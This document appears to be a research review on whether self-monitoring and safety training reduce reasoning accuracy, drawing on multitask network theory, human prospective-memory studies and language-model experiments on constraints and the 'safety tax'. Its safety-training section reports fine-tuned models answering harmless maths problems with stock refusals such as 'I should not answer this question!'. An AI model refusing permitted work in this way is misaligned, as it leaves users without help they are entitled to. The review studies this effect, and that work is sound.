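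Colour naming and word reading both produce speech, while word reading and button pressing both use the representation of words as input. Colour naming and button pressing share neither, but they still interfere. The network has to activate the word to press the button, and it has to enable speech output to name the colour. Word reading connects the two, so the word also activates a spoken response, which competes with the colour's name. Because all three pairs interfere, the network can do only one of the tasks at a time.

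The network could instead learn a second representation of words that connects only to the hand. Two of the three conflicts then disappear.

| Pair of tasks | One representation of words | Separate representations of words |
|---|---|---|
| Colour naming and word reading | Interfere (both use speech) | Interfere (both use speech) |
| Word reading and button pressing | Interfere (both use the same word representation) | Don't interfere |
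| Colour naming and button pressing | Interfere (through word reading) | Don't interfere |
| Most tasks at once | 1 | 2 |

Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017), in *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, tested this rule on 480 networks that had each learned between 4 and 30 tasks. They recorded a network's average activity on each task alone, and counted two tasks as sharing a representation if their patterns correlated above 0.8. The size of the largest set of tasks predicted to be free of interference almost perfectly matched the largest number that the network could do at once with over 90% accuracy. Measurements of single tasks therefore predicted which combinations would fail. The networks were tiny, though, and the researchers had fixed some connections so that tasks with the same input would share a representation. The experiment doesn't show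 how much overlap a network would develop without those fixed connections.

### How fast the number falls

A network with ten inputs and ten outputs has ten tasks if each input connects only to its own output, and it can do them all at once. If every input connects to every output, the network has a hundred tasks but can do only one at a time, because any two tasks either share an input or output or are linked by a third task that connects the input of one to the output of the other.

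Even partial overlap between tasks sharply limits how many can usefully run at once. Feng and colleagues simulated networks of 10 to 1,000 tasks. Each task's input also fed the outputs of other tasks, equal in number to a fifth of the network, and sent them a conflicting signal three times out of four. Overall performance was best with 7 tasks running at once in a network of 10, 17 in a network of 100, and just over 20 in a network of 1,000. In a second version, where each answer built up gradually from noisy evidence, the best number stayed below 14 at every network size.

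Other researchers have found the same steep fall by mathematical analysis. Musslick and Cohen (2019), in *A Mechanistic Account of Constraints on Control-Dependent Processing*, summarise a 2016 analysis in which the number of tasks a network could do at once hardly depended on its size. Musslick and colleagues also found that a network can do more tasks at once if the overlap is concentrated on one output. *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking* (2016) proves that, above a certain density, denser networks can do fewer tasks at once, and gives evidence that interference grows with the number of layers.

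How much a larger network helps depends on whether each task overlaps with a fixed share of the other tasks or a fixed number of them. Feng and colleagues' simulations used a fixed share, so each input fed the outputs of 2 other tasks in a network of 10 tasks but 200 in a network of 1,000. Petri and colleagues found that with a fixed number, the maximum number of simultaneous tasks grows in proportion to the network's size. But reaching that maximum requires a free choice of tasks. If the tasks are chosen at random, the expected number that the network can perform at once grows much more slowly than the network does.

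Even so, Feng and colleagues found that their models could do 10 to 30 tasks at once in most settings, while people can usually do only one demanding task at a time. The researchers suggest that real tasks pass through more stages than simulated ones, and so can interfere with each other in more places. The theory explains why a large brain could have a low limit, but not yet why the limit is so close to one.

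### Why a learner would accept the limit

Musslick and Cohen (2021), in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, argue that the brain shares representations between tasks because sharing makes learning faster, even though separate representations would allow more parallel work. A person who can already recognise words can quickly learn to press buttons for them, because they only have to connect an existing representation to a new response. Sharing also helps people generalise, since improving a representation for one task improves it for every task that uses it. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) reports the same trade-off between learning and multitasking in deeper networks that learn more complex tasks.

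Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, calculated when sharing is the better choice. Their learner faces 1,000 trials. On 70% of them it has one task, and on the rest it has two, three or four with equal probability. Each correct answer earns one point. With separate representations, the learner does all the tasks at once. With shared ones it does them in turn, and loses C points on the second task, 2C on the third and 3C on the fourth. The two choices are equally good when

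C = 2 × E[n] × (1 − r) / E[n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of tasks in a trial, E[ ] is an average over trials, and r compares how long the learner benefits from each choice after mastering it. For these trials E[n] is 1.6 and E[n(n − 1)] is 2, so C = 1.6 × (1 − r). Suppose the learner masters shared representations after 200 trials and separate ones after 400. If 800 trials remain after mastering the shared representations and 600 after mastering the separate ones, r is 0.75 and C is 0.4. Sharing is then better unless each further place in the queue takes away more than 0.4 points. Sagiv and colleagues find that this threshold rises to about 0.75 if the learner also values early points somewhat more than late ones.

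The calculation assumes that shared representations are quicker to learn, as earlier simulations had found in networks. It shows that a sensible learner could prefer sharing even if that means doing one thing at a time, but it isn't evidence that human brains made this trade-off.

### What the theory predicts for self-monitoring

None of these networks monitored its own processing, so applying the theory to self-monitoring requires assuming that solving a problem and monitoring the solution are two tasks. Solving uses the current thought to produce the next one, and monitoring uses it to produce a verdict. Because the tasks share an input, they interfere by the rule above. An unrelated second task, such as remembering a pattern of dots, should share much less with the reasoning. Self-monitoring should therefore impair reasoning more than an unrelated task of equal difficulty.

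The puzzle about the neighbours shows how this might happen. To solve it, a person has to think of the fish as a pet that belongs in one of five houses. To check for thoughts about food, they have to consider whether the fish counts as food. Both tasks use the concept of a fish but need different parts of its meaning. Someone watching for thoughts about trains wouldn't have this problem.

But the theory also gives reason to expect a smaller drop in performance. Musslick and colleagues count two responses to the same stimulus as a single task with a richer response. A person who names a colour while pointing to a patch of the same colour needs to represent the colour only once. A monitor that only judges the solver's current thought might work the same way and reduce performance very little.

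Musslick and Cohen's 2019 simulations also suggest that overlap is harmless without conflict. The simulations trained networks on two tasks that shared no inputs or outputs, and varied the amount of training on tasks that linked the two, as word reading links colour naming to button pressing. Without training on the linking tasks, the network could do the two tasks at once. With even 30% as much training on the linking tasks as on the others, its accuracy when doing both at once fell.

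The theory therefore predicts that monitoring will substantially reduce performance only when the check needs the shared representations to hold something the reasoning doesn't. For example, a model may need to find only the mass of a compound to solve a chemistry problem, but a safety rule may require it to consider what the compound could be used for. Comparing the current step with an earlier one could cause the same conflict, but noticing a forbidden word in a step probably wouldn't.

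Taking turns may not remove the interference either. Musslick and Cohen gave some of their networks persistence, so that each unit's input was a mixture of the new and the old:

input now = (1 − p) × new input + p × previous input

After the network switches tasks, a share p^n of the old input remains n steps later. If p is 0.9, 35% remains after ten steps, and if p is 0.5, only 0.1% does. The leftover input can delay the next task, which would explain the slow responses in the tone-and-letter experiments without assuming a central bottleneck. A person who alternates between solving a puzzle and checking their thoughts might face a similar delay at every switch.

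### Overlap inside language models

Unlike these small networks, a transformer keeps its internal activity for earlier tokens, and later tokens can read that activity without changing it. If a model writes a step and then writes a check on it, the check doesn't overwrite the step. Cross-talk seems more likely when the model has to reason and monitor silently while producing a single token. If so, silent monitoring should reduce accuracy more than written monitoring, which would mostly use extra tokens.

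Some results on distractors and second tasks fit the overlap view. Gupta and colleagues found that distractors resembling the target problem hurt maths and analogies but not chains of facts, where the names in the question identified the right chain. This fits the idea that overlap does harm only when it creates conflict. The overlap view could also explain why Claude Sonnet 5 counted fewer symbols while following a chain of pointers but lost little with a harder rule about a grid. Counting and following pointers might both require the model to keep its place in a list. But this explanation was made after the results were known, without measuring what the tasks share.

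A direct test would adapt Petri and colleagues' method. Language models often represent a concept as a direction, meaning a particular combination of activity across many units. A researcher could record a model's activity while it solves problems and again while it checks finished text against a safety rule, then calculate how closely the two sets of directions align. For comparison, they would need to repeat this with an unrelated task in place of the safety check, because any two tasks in English probably have something in common. They would also need to show that closer alignment predicts a greater loss of accuracy when the model does both tasks together.

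None of the language-model experiments described so far makes this comparison. Gupta and colleagues' classifier comes closest, since it uses 30 measurements of a model's internal activity, such as how strong the activity is, how widely it spreads and how much it changes between layers. But two tasks could match on all of these and still use different directions. They also didn't test a safety rule, so their results aren't evidence for or against the prediction about self-monitoring. A loss of accuracy after safety fine-tuning wouldn't settle the question, because training could damage weights that reasoning uses even if the model monitors nothing.

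### The capacity theorist's reply

A capacity theorist can object that the overlap view can explain any result, because its supporters can say that two tasks share a representation if they interfere and use separate ones if they don't. Musslick and Cohen acknowledge this problem in their 2021 review and quote Meyer and Kieras's warning that theories with many resources could become an "amorphous potpourri of theoretical concepts". Petri and colleagues avoided the circularity by measuring overlap before they tested the combined tasks, but they did so in networks with a hundred units in the middle layer, and nobody can yet list the representations that a person uses to solve a puzzle.

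De Neys's syllogism results are better evidence for a general capacity limit, because remembering the dots impaired reasoning that had so little to do with them. Musslick and Cohen can reply that working memory is a set of representations shared by all tasks that have to keep information active. This fits the result, but if almost every demanding task shares working memory, overlap there has much the same effect as a general limit. The two views then differ mainly on why the limit exists. Feng and colleagues accept that limits on control itself may operate alongside cross-talk.

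The capacity and overlap views differ on whether the subject of a check matters. Suppose a model has to watch for weapons chemistry while it solves either chemistry problems or equally hard geometry problems. The capacity view predicts the same drop in performance on both if the check is equally demanding, while the overlap view predicts a larger drop on chemistry. A larger drop on chemistry wouldn't prove that shared representations caused it, because the check might also make the model more cautious about chemistry, so that it abandons correct reasoning it could have finished.

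## The view that the cost is a shift in caution and attention

Caution alone might explain much of the monitoring cost. A person watching for thoughts about food may reason about the five neighbours as well as ever, but wait a little longer before accepting each deduction in case a thought about food comes up. They would take longer to solve the puzzle without running short of capacity. The best evidence for this explanation comes from research on prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something when a cue appears, such as passing on a message when a colleague walks in.

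### Slowing down for a cue that doesn't come

In a typical experiment, people do a simple main task and also have to respond to an occasional cue. For example, they press one of two keys to show whether a string of letters is a word, but press a third key if the word is "sister". In 2003 the psychologist Rebekah Smith reported that people given an instruction like this were slower on the main task even on trials without a cue. A safety rule might similarly slow a language model down on problems that have nothing dangerous in them. But the people in these experiments watched a screen, not their own thoughts, so the results are about monitoring in general.

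The slowing can be small. In *Looking for cues over time* (2025), people took 0.836 seconds to respond when they had only the main task. When they also had the cue task, they took 0.844 seconds if the main task already made them process the feature that defined the cue. If it didn't, which made the cue "non-focal", they took 0.886 seconds, 6% longer than with the main task alone.

Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary Conditions on Delayed Responding Theories of PM*, use the word task to explain the difference between focal and non-focal cues. The word "sister" is a focal cue because people have to recognise each word anyway. "Any word starting with S" is a non-focal cue because people can decide whether a string of letters is a word without paying attention to its first letter. People almost always detect focal cues more often than non-focal ones, and they usually do the main task faster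 or more accurately while looking for focal cues.

Safety rules can probably be focal or non-focal too. A rule against mentioning one particular explosive would be focal, because a model solving a chemistry problem already has to represent the compounds in it. A rule against any step that could help someone build a weapon would be non-focal, because the model can solve the problem without considering what each step could be used for. If models resemble people in this respect, the second rule should reduce performance more, even if neither rule ever applies.

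Smith explained the slowing with a capacity theory, in which people notice the cue only if they prepare for it, and preparing takes some of their limited attention. Anna-Lisa Cohen and colleagues (2008) wrote in *Number of cues influences the cost of remembering to remember* that the theory implies remembering the cue always impairs performance on the main task at least slightly. Smith and colleagues later added that people needn't prepare all the time, and may not think about the instruction until they begin the task in which the cue can appear.

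Anderson, Strube and McDaniel (2019), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Costs in Prospective Memory*, pooled studies that had measured performance on the main task with and without a cue, and tested which features of an experiment predicted how much the cue slowed people. They interpreted the results in two ways: people were monitoring for the cue, or they were deliberately delaying their answers. Average response times can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict slowing. Both also explain why non-focal cues slow people more. A capacity theorist can say that such cues take more attention to find, while the delay explanation, which Anderson and McDaniel discuss in *Retrieval in prospective memory*, is that people wait longer when they expect the cue to take longer to register.

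### How waiting differs from thinking more slowly

To separate these explanations, psychologists use evidence-accumulation models, which treat a decision as a race. Each possible answer has a counter that fills with evidence for that answer. The person gives the answer whose counter reaches its threshold first. In a simple version,

response time = (threshold − head start) / rate + other time

The head start is any evidence already in the counter when the stimulus appears, and "other time" is the time taken to see the stimulus and move a finger. A cautious person raises the threshold, and a person with less capacity to spare accumulates evidence at a lower rate.

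Suppose the counter for the correct answer gains 1 unit per millisecond, the counter for the wrong answer gains 0.7, and each needs 500 units. If both started empty, the correct answer would always win. But people sometimes lean towards an answer before they have looked properly, so suppose the wrong counter gets a random head start between 0 and 200 units. The correct counter fills in 500 milliseconds, during which the wrong one gains 350. The wrong answer wins whenever its head start is above 150, which happens a quarter of the time.

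If the person raises both thresholds to 600, the correct counter takes 600 milliseconds to get there. The wrong counter gains 420 units in that time, so it needs a head start above 180 to win, which happens only a tenth of the time. If both rates fall by a sixth instead, the correct counter also takes 600 milliseconds, but the person still errs a quarter of the time. If only the correct answer's rate falls, because the person takes in the evidence less well, errors become more frequent.

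| What changes | Time for the correct counter to fill | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 ms | 25% |
| Both thresholds rise by a fifth | 600 ms | 10% |
| Both rates fall by a sixth | 600 ms | 25% |
| Only the correct answer's rate falls by a sixth | 600 ms | 60% |

The last three rows show the same slowing but very different error rates, so researchers fit these models to the errors and the whole spread of response times, not just the average time.

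The cue has its own counter. If that counter takes 560 milliseconds to fill, a person who answers after 500 milliseconds will miss the cue, but one who takes 600 will usually catch it. Waiting longer therefore improves detection, as long as the cue's counter doesn't slow down too.

### Evidence that people raise their thresholds

Two early studies fitted a model of this kind to prospective memory experiments and found that the cue task lowered the rates. This seemed to support the idea of shared capacity because, as *Cognitive Modeling of Prospective Memory* (2021) explains, estimated rates agree with other measures of capacity and fall when experimenters give people a second task.

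Heathcote, Loft and Remington (2015), in *Slow down and remember to remember!*, reanalysed the data from both studies using two different models and added two new data sets better suited to the method. They found that the cue task had little effect on the rates but consistently raised the thresholds. They proposed that people hold back their usual response to give the response to the cue time to develop, which they call delay theory.

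They also reanalysed an experiment in which only some of the stimuli could have contained a cue, and found that people had selectively raised their thresholds for the responses that went with those stimuli. For example, someone who knows that the cue will be a real word can wait longer before answering "word" while still answering "not a word" as quickly as usual. A general loss of capacity would not produce this selective delay.

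Strickland and colleagues extended the model in 2018 by giving the cue its own counter, and varied how focal and how important the cue was. *Quantifying the effects of prospective memory and ongoing task difficulty* (Boag, Strickland and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and later experiments with the same model. In simple tasks such as judging words, most of the slowing came from higher thresholds on the main task, not from a loss of processing capacity, although non-focal cues filled their counter more slowly than focal ones. When a cue appeared, people also inhibited their usual response, so evidence for it built up more slowly. This inhibition was stronger for focal cues. It helps people respond to the cue and has no effect on trials without one.

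The evidence for delay doesn't rule out monitoring. In *Proceeding with care for successful prospective memory*, Anderson, Rummel and McDaniel examine whether people delay their answers or actively look for cues. The two are hard to separate because waiting only helps if the person processes the cue during the wait, and the model might estimate a high threshold for someone who checks each word for a cue before answering. A higher threshold shows that people respond later than they could have, but not what they do in the extra time.

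Caution also can't explain every result. According to *Dissociating sub-processes of aftereffects of completed intentions*, people with a cue task are slower on the main task and sometimes make more errors, whereas someone who only waited for more evidence should make fewer.

### A harder task and a loss of capacity

Judging whether a string of letters is a word is so easy for most adults that they may have capacity left over for the cue. Boag and colleagues therefore tested the model on air traffic control. Forty-eight people each judged 1,600 pairs of aircraft, with eight seconds to decide whether the two would pass less than five nautical miles apart. In a fifth of the pairs, the speeds met a rule that called for a third response. The easy rule applied when either aircraft's displayed speed ended in 0 or 5. The hard rule applied when the difference between the two speeds ended in 7, so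 people had to subtract to check it.

People took 2.71 seconds on average to judge the flight paths under the easy rule and 3.35 seconds under the hard one. Their accuracy at this main task fell only from 80.1% to 78.6%, but the share of cues they detected fell from 84% to 68%.

Both explanations were partly right. Under the hard rule, people raised their thresholds for judging the flight paths, as delay theory predicts. But the overall rate at which they gathered evidence about them also fell, which suggests that the rule took capacity from the main task. When Boag and colleagues removed one process at a time from the model, its fit worsened more without the changes in rate than without the changes in threshold, so loss of capacity seems to have mattered more here. The quality of the evidence, meaning how well it distinguished safe pairs from unsafe ones, didn't depend on the rule people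 followed, which fits the small loss in accuracy.

This experiment had no condition without a cue, so it measures the effect of making a rule harder, not of adding one. The model also assumed that "other time" was the same under both rules, so if people did the subtraction before looking at the flight paths, it would have had to represent this delay as a higher threshold or a lower rate. Some of the apparent loss of capacity may therefore be time spent on the subtraction, as in the bottleneck model. Boag and colleagues compared only versions of their own model and don't claim that it is better than other models.

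The deadline seems to have limited how cautious people could be. The hard rule added 0.79 seconds when the flight paths were easy to judge but only 0.51 seconds when they were hard, and people raised their thresholds less for the hard ones. Boag and colleagues suggest that people would have risked running out of time if they had waited longer.

If self-monitoring works in the same way, a check that requires little thought should mainly make people slower, while a demanding check on a demanding problem should also leave less capacity for the reasoning. Caution should be greatest at the steps where forbidden content might turn up, so someone watching for weapons chemistry would slow down on a chemistry problem but hardly at all on geometry. The overlap view also predicts that performance will suffer more on chemistry, but the views differ when there is no time limit. A person who is only being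 cautious should then get as many chemistry problems right as before, or more.

### Constraints that a model had already met

An added instruction could change how a language model approaches a problem or where it directs its attention, even though the model can't hold back a key press as a person can. Qi and colleagues ran the closest test, an experiment with self-evident constraints. These shouldn't make a problem harder, because the model has already satisfied them.

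The test used 1,000 maths problems, 1,200 questions that require combining several facts, and just over 300 programming tasks. Qi and colleagues described each successful answer's length, method, style and structure, and a word that it contained or didn't contain. They turned each of these five features into an instruction, added all five to the original problem and asked the model to solve it again.

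In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to find the total number of crabs when Bo has 40, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. It also had to write at least 18 sentences, use headings and avoid the word "metal". It correctly worked out that the three had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, but added these up to 86 instead of 122. Near the end it wrote a section verifying its answer, but rechecked only how many crabs each person had, not the sum. The model could plainly add three numbers, so the mistake looks more like inattention than lack of ability. The answer was also very long for such a simple problem.

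The ban on "metal" resembles a self-monitoring constraint because this model wrote its working in its answer, so the ban restricted the working too. Most of the other constraints concerned the form of the answer, so the results mainly show the effect of added instructions in general.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 91.4% of its successes on average, more than any of the other 20 models. It kept 96.7% on maths, 92.6% on programming and 85.0% on the questions that combined facts. Others lost far more on some tasks. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, kept 94.3% on maths but only 50.8% on programming. Smaller models tended to lose more, and the loss also varied with a model's training.

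Some of these answers failed even though the reasoning was correct. One programming task asked for a function with a particular name to report whether two intervals overlapped. An added constraint required the name of a function or variable to include the word "close". Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the correct logic but put "close" into the required function name, so the answer failed. Qi and colleagues read 50 failed answers and found that some had faulty reasoning, while others had correct reasoning but broke a requirement. On maths, models that write a long chain of thought often failed in the second way, while models that answer directly were more prone to faulty reasoning. For reasoning models, the scores can therefore overstate how much the constraints affected reasoning.

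A few of the constraints were also not self-evident. Qi and colleagues checked 200 of them by hand and found five that didn't match the answer they came from. If that rate holds throughout, about one prompt in eight contained at least one constraint that the original answer hadn't met.

### What happens as the constraints multiply

If constraints use up a limited capacity, each new constraint should use a little more. Qi and colleagues tested this on maths problems by requiring eight models to include between 1 and 16 keywords from the original answer. Averaged across models and keyword counts, they included the required words more than 94% of the time but solved only 84% of the problems. Performance fell steeply over the first five keywords and then levelled off.

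Their results for the five types of constraint show a similar pattern. The 15 models with up to 72 billion parameters kept an average of 89% of their maths successes when the prompt contained one constraint and 87% when it contained all five, so most of the loss came with the first constraint. This is easier to explain if an added instruction changes how the model approaches the problem, since the first instruction might cause that change and further ones might add little to it.

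In programming, by contrast, the same models kept 80% of their successes with one constraint and 64% with five. The drop may reflect growing demands on capacity, but each extra constraint is also another chance to break a strict requirement, as Gemini did with the function's name.

The loss might also level off because later keywords are words the model would have used anyway, so requiring them would add almost no difficulty. Any change to the prompt would also have caused some of the loss that appears with the first constraint.

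### How much of the loss comes from the constraints

Luck accounts for some of the loss, because the test used only problems that a model had already solved. Suppose a model reliably solves 80 problems out of 100, never solves 10, and has an even chance on the other 10, depending on the wording. It solves 85 the first time, and those 85 go into the test. If someone then rewords every problem, the model solves the 80 reliable ones again and about half of the five lucky ones, so it solves 82.5 of the 85, or 97%. Its accuracy on all 100 problems is still 85%, because it also solves about half of the five it first missed by chance, which the test left out.

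Qi and colleagues set the models to choose the most likely token at every step, so the same prompt would usually produce the same answer. But a small change in wording can still change the answer, so the effect of the constraints should be compared with the effect of rewording, which they tested on six models in maths. When the problems were reworded, the models still solved between 92.6% and 97.9% of those they had solved before. With the constraints, this share was 2.9 to 8.0 percentage points lower. These figures are averages for the six models and also include three other ways of arranging the prompt.

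| Prompt | Successes kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Problem reworded to the same length, no constraints | 94.6 |
| Problem, then constraints | 89.4 |
| Constraints, then problem | 88.6 |
| Instruction to put the correct solution before the constraints | 89.9 |
| Instruction to think first, then write an answer that meets the constraints | 87.1 |

On average, about half of the loss came from rewording and half from the constraints. Some of the loss from the constraints may also be due to luck, because instructions about length and style probably change an answer more than a paraphrase does, so more lucky successes could turn into failures. A better test would also take constraints from a model's failed answers and count how many of those problems the model then solved.

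The control didn't include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lost 3.3 points on maths. That is less than the six models lost on average from rewording alone, so the constraints may have had no effect on its maths. The 91.4% average depends heavily on the questions that combined facts, which had no such control. Claude answered only 45% of these correctly to begin with, so more of its successes there were probably lucky.

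People can change their thresholds when an experimenter changes their priorities, so an instruction to put the solution first should remove a loss that comes from caution. With that instruction (fourth row of the table), Llama 3.1 8B recovered about half of the loss that the constraints had caused, but the average across models hardly changed. The models may not have been able to follow the instruction, or their loss may not come from anything that works like a person's priorities.

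### Attention to the constraints

Qi and colleagues also looked inside seven models while they solved maths problems. At each step, they found the smallest set of tokens that received half of each attention head's weight, and calculated

attention score = share of constraint tokens in this set / share of constraint tokens in all the text so far

Suppose the constraints make up a tenth of the text and account for 4 of the 20 tokens that together get half of the attention weight. The score is 0.2 / 0.1, or 2, so the constraints appear among those tokens twice as often as their length would predict. Qi and colleagues averaged the score over all the heads in the last four layers.

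Models usually had a higher score when they failed than when they succeeded, and the difference grew towards the end of the answer. Qi and colleagues suggest that too much attention to the constraints may interfere with the reasoning. This would parallel the human results, with attention moving from the problem to the rule even though the rule requires nothing new.

But the finding is a correlation, and the errors could be causing the shift in attention. A model that has lost track of a problem has little useful reasoning to attend to, so more of its attention may go to the instructions. Difficulty could also cause both, if hard problems lead to more errors and also make the constraints harder to satisfy. Some of the failures came from attempts to meet a constraint, so the model would have attended heavily to that constraint whether or not its reasoning suffered.

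The way the score is calculated may also exaggerate the difference. As an answer gets longer, the constraints make up a smaller share of the text. If that share falls from a tenth to a twentieth while the constraints still supply 4 of the 20 most attended tokens, the score rises from 2 to 4, even though the model attends to them no more than before. So if failed answers were longer than successful ones, they would tend to end with higher scores simply because of their length.

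To show that attention causes the failures, researchers would have to change it. They could reduce the attention weight on the constraint tokens while the model solves a problem and see whether it gets more answers right. They would also need to do the same for an equally long piece of harmless text, in case any such change affects accuracy.

### Whether models make up for the loss by writing more

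A cautious person takes longer but is usually just as accurate. A model given a constraint could similarly write more reasoning before it answers.

Qi and colleagues didn't report how many tokens the models used, so their results can't show whether any model reasoned for longer in response to the constraints. A model that did could have reached the limit of 8,192 tokens per answer and failed, just as a cautious air traffic controller might miss the deadline. The instruction to think first lowered the average share of successes that models kept. Most of that drop came from GLM-Z1-32B, which kept 77.9% of its successes with this instruction and 89.9% with the standard prompt. It may have reached the token limit, but the token counts would be needed to confirm this.

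The clearest evidence from 2026 on reasoning length points the other way. Rodionov and colleagues found that models wrote less reasoning when a problem included irrelevant material, and that one of them cut its double-checking most of all. Their models had no rule to follow, so a safety rule might have a different effect. But the result shows that a more complicated prompt doesn't always make a model more careful.

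Caution may also be less useful to a model than to a person. In the human experiments, people who wait longer have more time to reach the correct answer. A more cautious model may write down doubts, and in Theron's experiment a written doubt about a correct step led models to abandon sound reasoning. A more cautious model could therefore use more tokens and get more answers wrong.

A fair test would let a model write as much as it needed and count the tokens it used on the problem separately from those it used on the check. If the model wrote more about the problem and regained its accuracy, its response to the rule would resemble human caution. If it used all the extra tokens on the check, they would reflect only the length of the second task.

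## The view that the loss comes from how models are trained to be safe

A language model could lose accuracy when its developers train it to be safe. On this view, the training examples are unlike the model's own way of reasoning, and learning to imitate them damages that reasoning. Monitoring itself need not reduce accuracy, whereas the capacity, overlap and caution views all assume that it interferes with reasoning while the reasoning is going on.

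The evidence comes from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Researchers test a model on maths, science or programming, fine-tune it to refuse harmful requests, and test it again. The accuracy it loses is called the safety tax. These experiments measure a side effect of training, not self-monitoring or the effect of a second task, because the test problems are harmless and come without a safety rule. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the trade-off back to image classifiers, which became less accurate when researchers trained them to withstand adversarial attacks.

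### Short refusals and written-out safety reasoning

The loss in reasoning models takes its name from *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's simplified account, a safe reasoning model goes through two stages of training. It first learns to reason, either from worked examples or by reinforcement learning, in which it produces attempts and training adjusts it towards those that score well. It then learns to refuse harmful requests. Huang and colleagues took three models that had already been through the reasoning stage and fine-tuned them on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals.

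The researchers compared two sets of refusals. In DirectRefusal, every example contains the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a polite refusal. In SafeChain, the model reasons for several paragraphs before refusing. In one example, someone asks for classified details of FBI investigations, and the model considers why they might want them, notes that sharing them would be illegal, and plans a courteous reply. The table gives the results for the model s1.1-32B on competition maths (AIME and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

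| Stage of training | AIME | MATH500 | GPQA | Average accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 65.20 | 40.40 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 91.60 | 58.59 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 48.80 | 35.35 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.00 | 87.40 | 51.52 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

Average accuracy fell by 30.91 points with DirectRefusal and by 7.09 with SafeChain. After DirectRefusal, the model did worse than it had before it learned to reason. The smaller drop with SafeChain suggests that thinking about safety isn't what hurts reasoning, because SafeChain teaches the model to write paragraphs of such thinking.

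The model was also less safe after training with SafeChain than with DirectRefusal, so SafeChain may have changed it less. But the amount of accuracy lost for a given gain in safety varies. Training another model, LIMO32B, with SafeChain lowered its GPQA score by 8 points and left its share of harmful answers at about 30%, where it had started.

The third model, DeepSeek32B, lost only 1.01 points on GPQA with SafeChain, or two questions out of 198. A model from the same DeepSeek-R1 family had written the SafeChain examples, so Huang and colleagues conjectured that examples hurt performance less when they resemble what the model would write anyway. But DeepSeek32B also didn't become much safer, as its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

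### Rewriting the examples in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the conjecture directly. They asked a smaller model, s1.1-7B, to rewrite each thought and refusal in its own words, then fine-tuned it on the result. If a rewrite was too long or included comments about the rewriting, they kept the original text. They did this with three data sets: DirectRefusal; STAR-1, whose long thoughts quote a safety policy; and R1-ACT, whose thoughts assess whether a request is harmful. The model's average accuracy before any safety training was 57.8%.

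| Data set | Accuracy with original examples (%) | Accuracy with rewritten examples (%) | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 77% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 58% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 20% |

The models were almost as safe with the rewritten examples as with the originals. DirectRefusal is the most useful comparison because the amount of safety reasoning hardly changes. In the example that Xie and colleagues show, the one-line thought becomes another single line, "For safety, I must not answer this question." With the rewritten examples, the model kept 30 points more accuracy although it had no less safety reasoning to learn, so most of the original loss can't have come from learning to think about safety.

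It's less certain that the match in style made the difference. The original data set repeats one sentence 1,000 times, so rewriting may have helped by adding variety. A useful control would have a different model do the rewriting, which would add variety without matching the style.

Some of the lost accuracy may not be lost ability either. Xie and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models kept repeating stock sentences from their training, which they say is why the models' answers to maths problems shared so few words with the original model's. A model that responds to an algebra problem with "I should not answer this question!" may still be able to solve it.

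The small recovery with STAR-1 is harder to explain on this view. In the printed example, the original thought starts "Okay, so the user is asking", much as the s1.1 models start their own reasoning, while the rewrite reads like a form, with labels such as "Safety Decision" and "Response Plan". A model asked to rephrase a text doesn't necessarily write the way it would have reasoned, so the rewriting may not have brought the examples any closer to the model's style.

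Xie and colleagues also report that accuracy falls as the model drifts from its original way of answering. When they fine-tuned s1.1-7B on increasing numbers of DirectRefusal examples, its accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% and its answers became less like the original model's. They then kept the number of examples at 600 and increased the share of rewritten ones from none to all. Accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, and the answers became more like the original model's.

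This is weaker support than it seems, because similarity was measured on the fine-tuned models' solutions to maths problems, not on the training examples. A model that starts getting maths wrong will write different solutions whatever the cause, so similarity and accuracy would probably fall together even if the style of the training examples didn't matter.

### Whether a loss remains when the data match

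A model can also write its own safety examples. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) told each model that a request was harmful and that it should refuse. They then removed this instruction and trained the model on the reasoning and refusal it had written. They also trained it on its ordinary answers to harmless requests, and used a separate safety model to discard unsafe text.

Across seven models, average reasoning accuracy changed by between −1.0 and +3.5 points, so there was almost no tax. Training two models of similar size but different families on each other's examples made both reason worse. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points after training on text from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. The DeepSeek model was the weaker reasoner, which might explain Qwen's loss but not why the DeepSeek model also got worse after training on Qwen's examples.

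Lee and colleagues then kept the model as its own teacher but deleted the reasoning from the refusals, leaving only the final answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B scored 64.1% on reasoning after this training, compared with 67.6% when the refusals included reasoning. Qwen3-0.6B scored 42.0% instead of 44.0%. Teaching a model to think about safety therefore preserved its accuracy better than teaching it to refuse without thinking. Lee and colleagues suggest that switching between thinking on harmless requests and not thinking on harmful ones may disrupt the model's habit of reasoning, though they didn't test this.

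One of their results counts against the data-gap explanation, because it shows that training on data quite unlike a model's own writing doesn't always harm its reasoning. They measured how predictable each data set was to the model using perplexity, which is 1 for text that a model predicts with certainty and rises as the text becomes more surprising. For Qwen3-1.7B, the self-written examples had a perplexity of 1.55 and STAR-1 had a perplexity of 7.35. Yet the model's reasoning accuracy was 65.0% after training on STAR-1, compared with 64.9% before.

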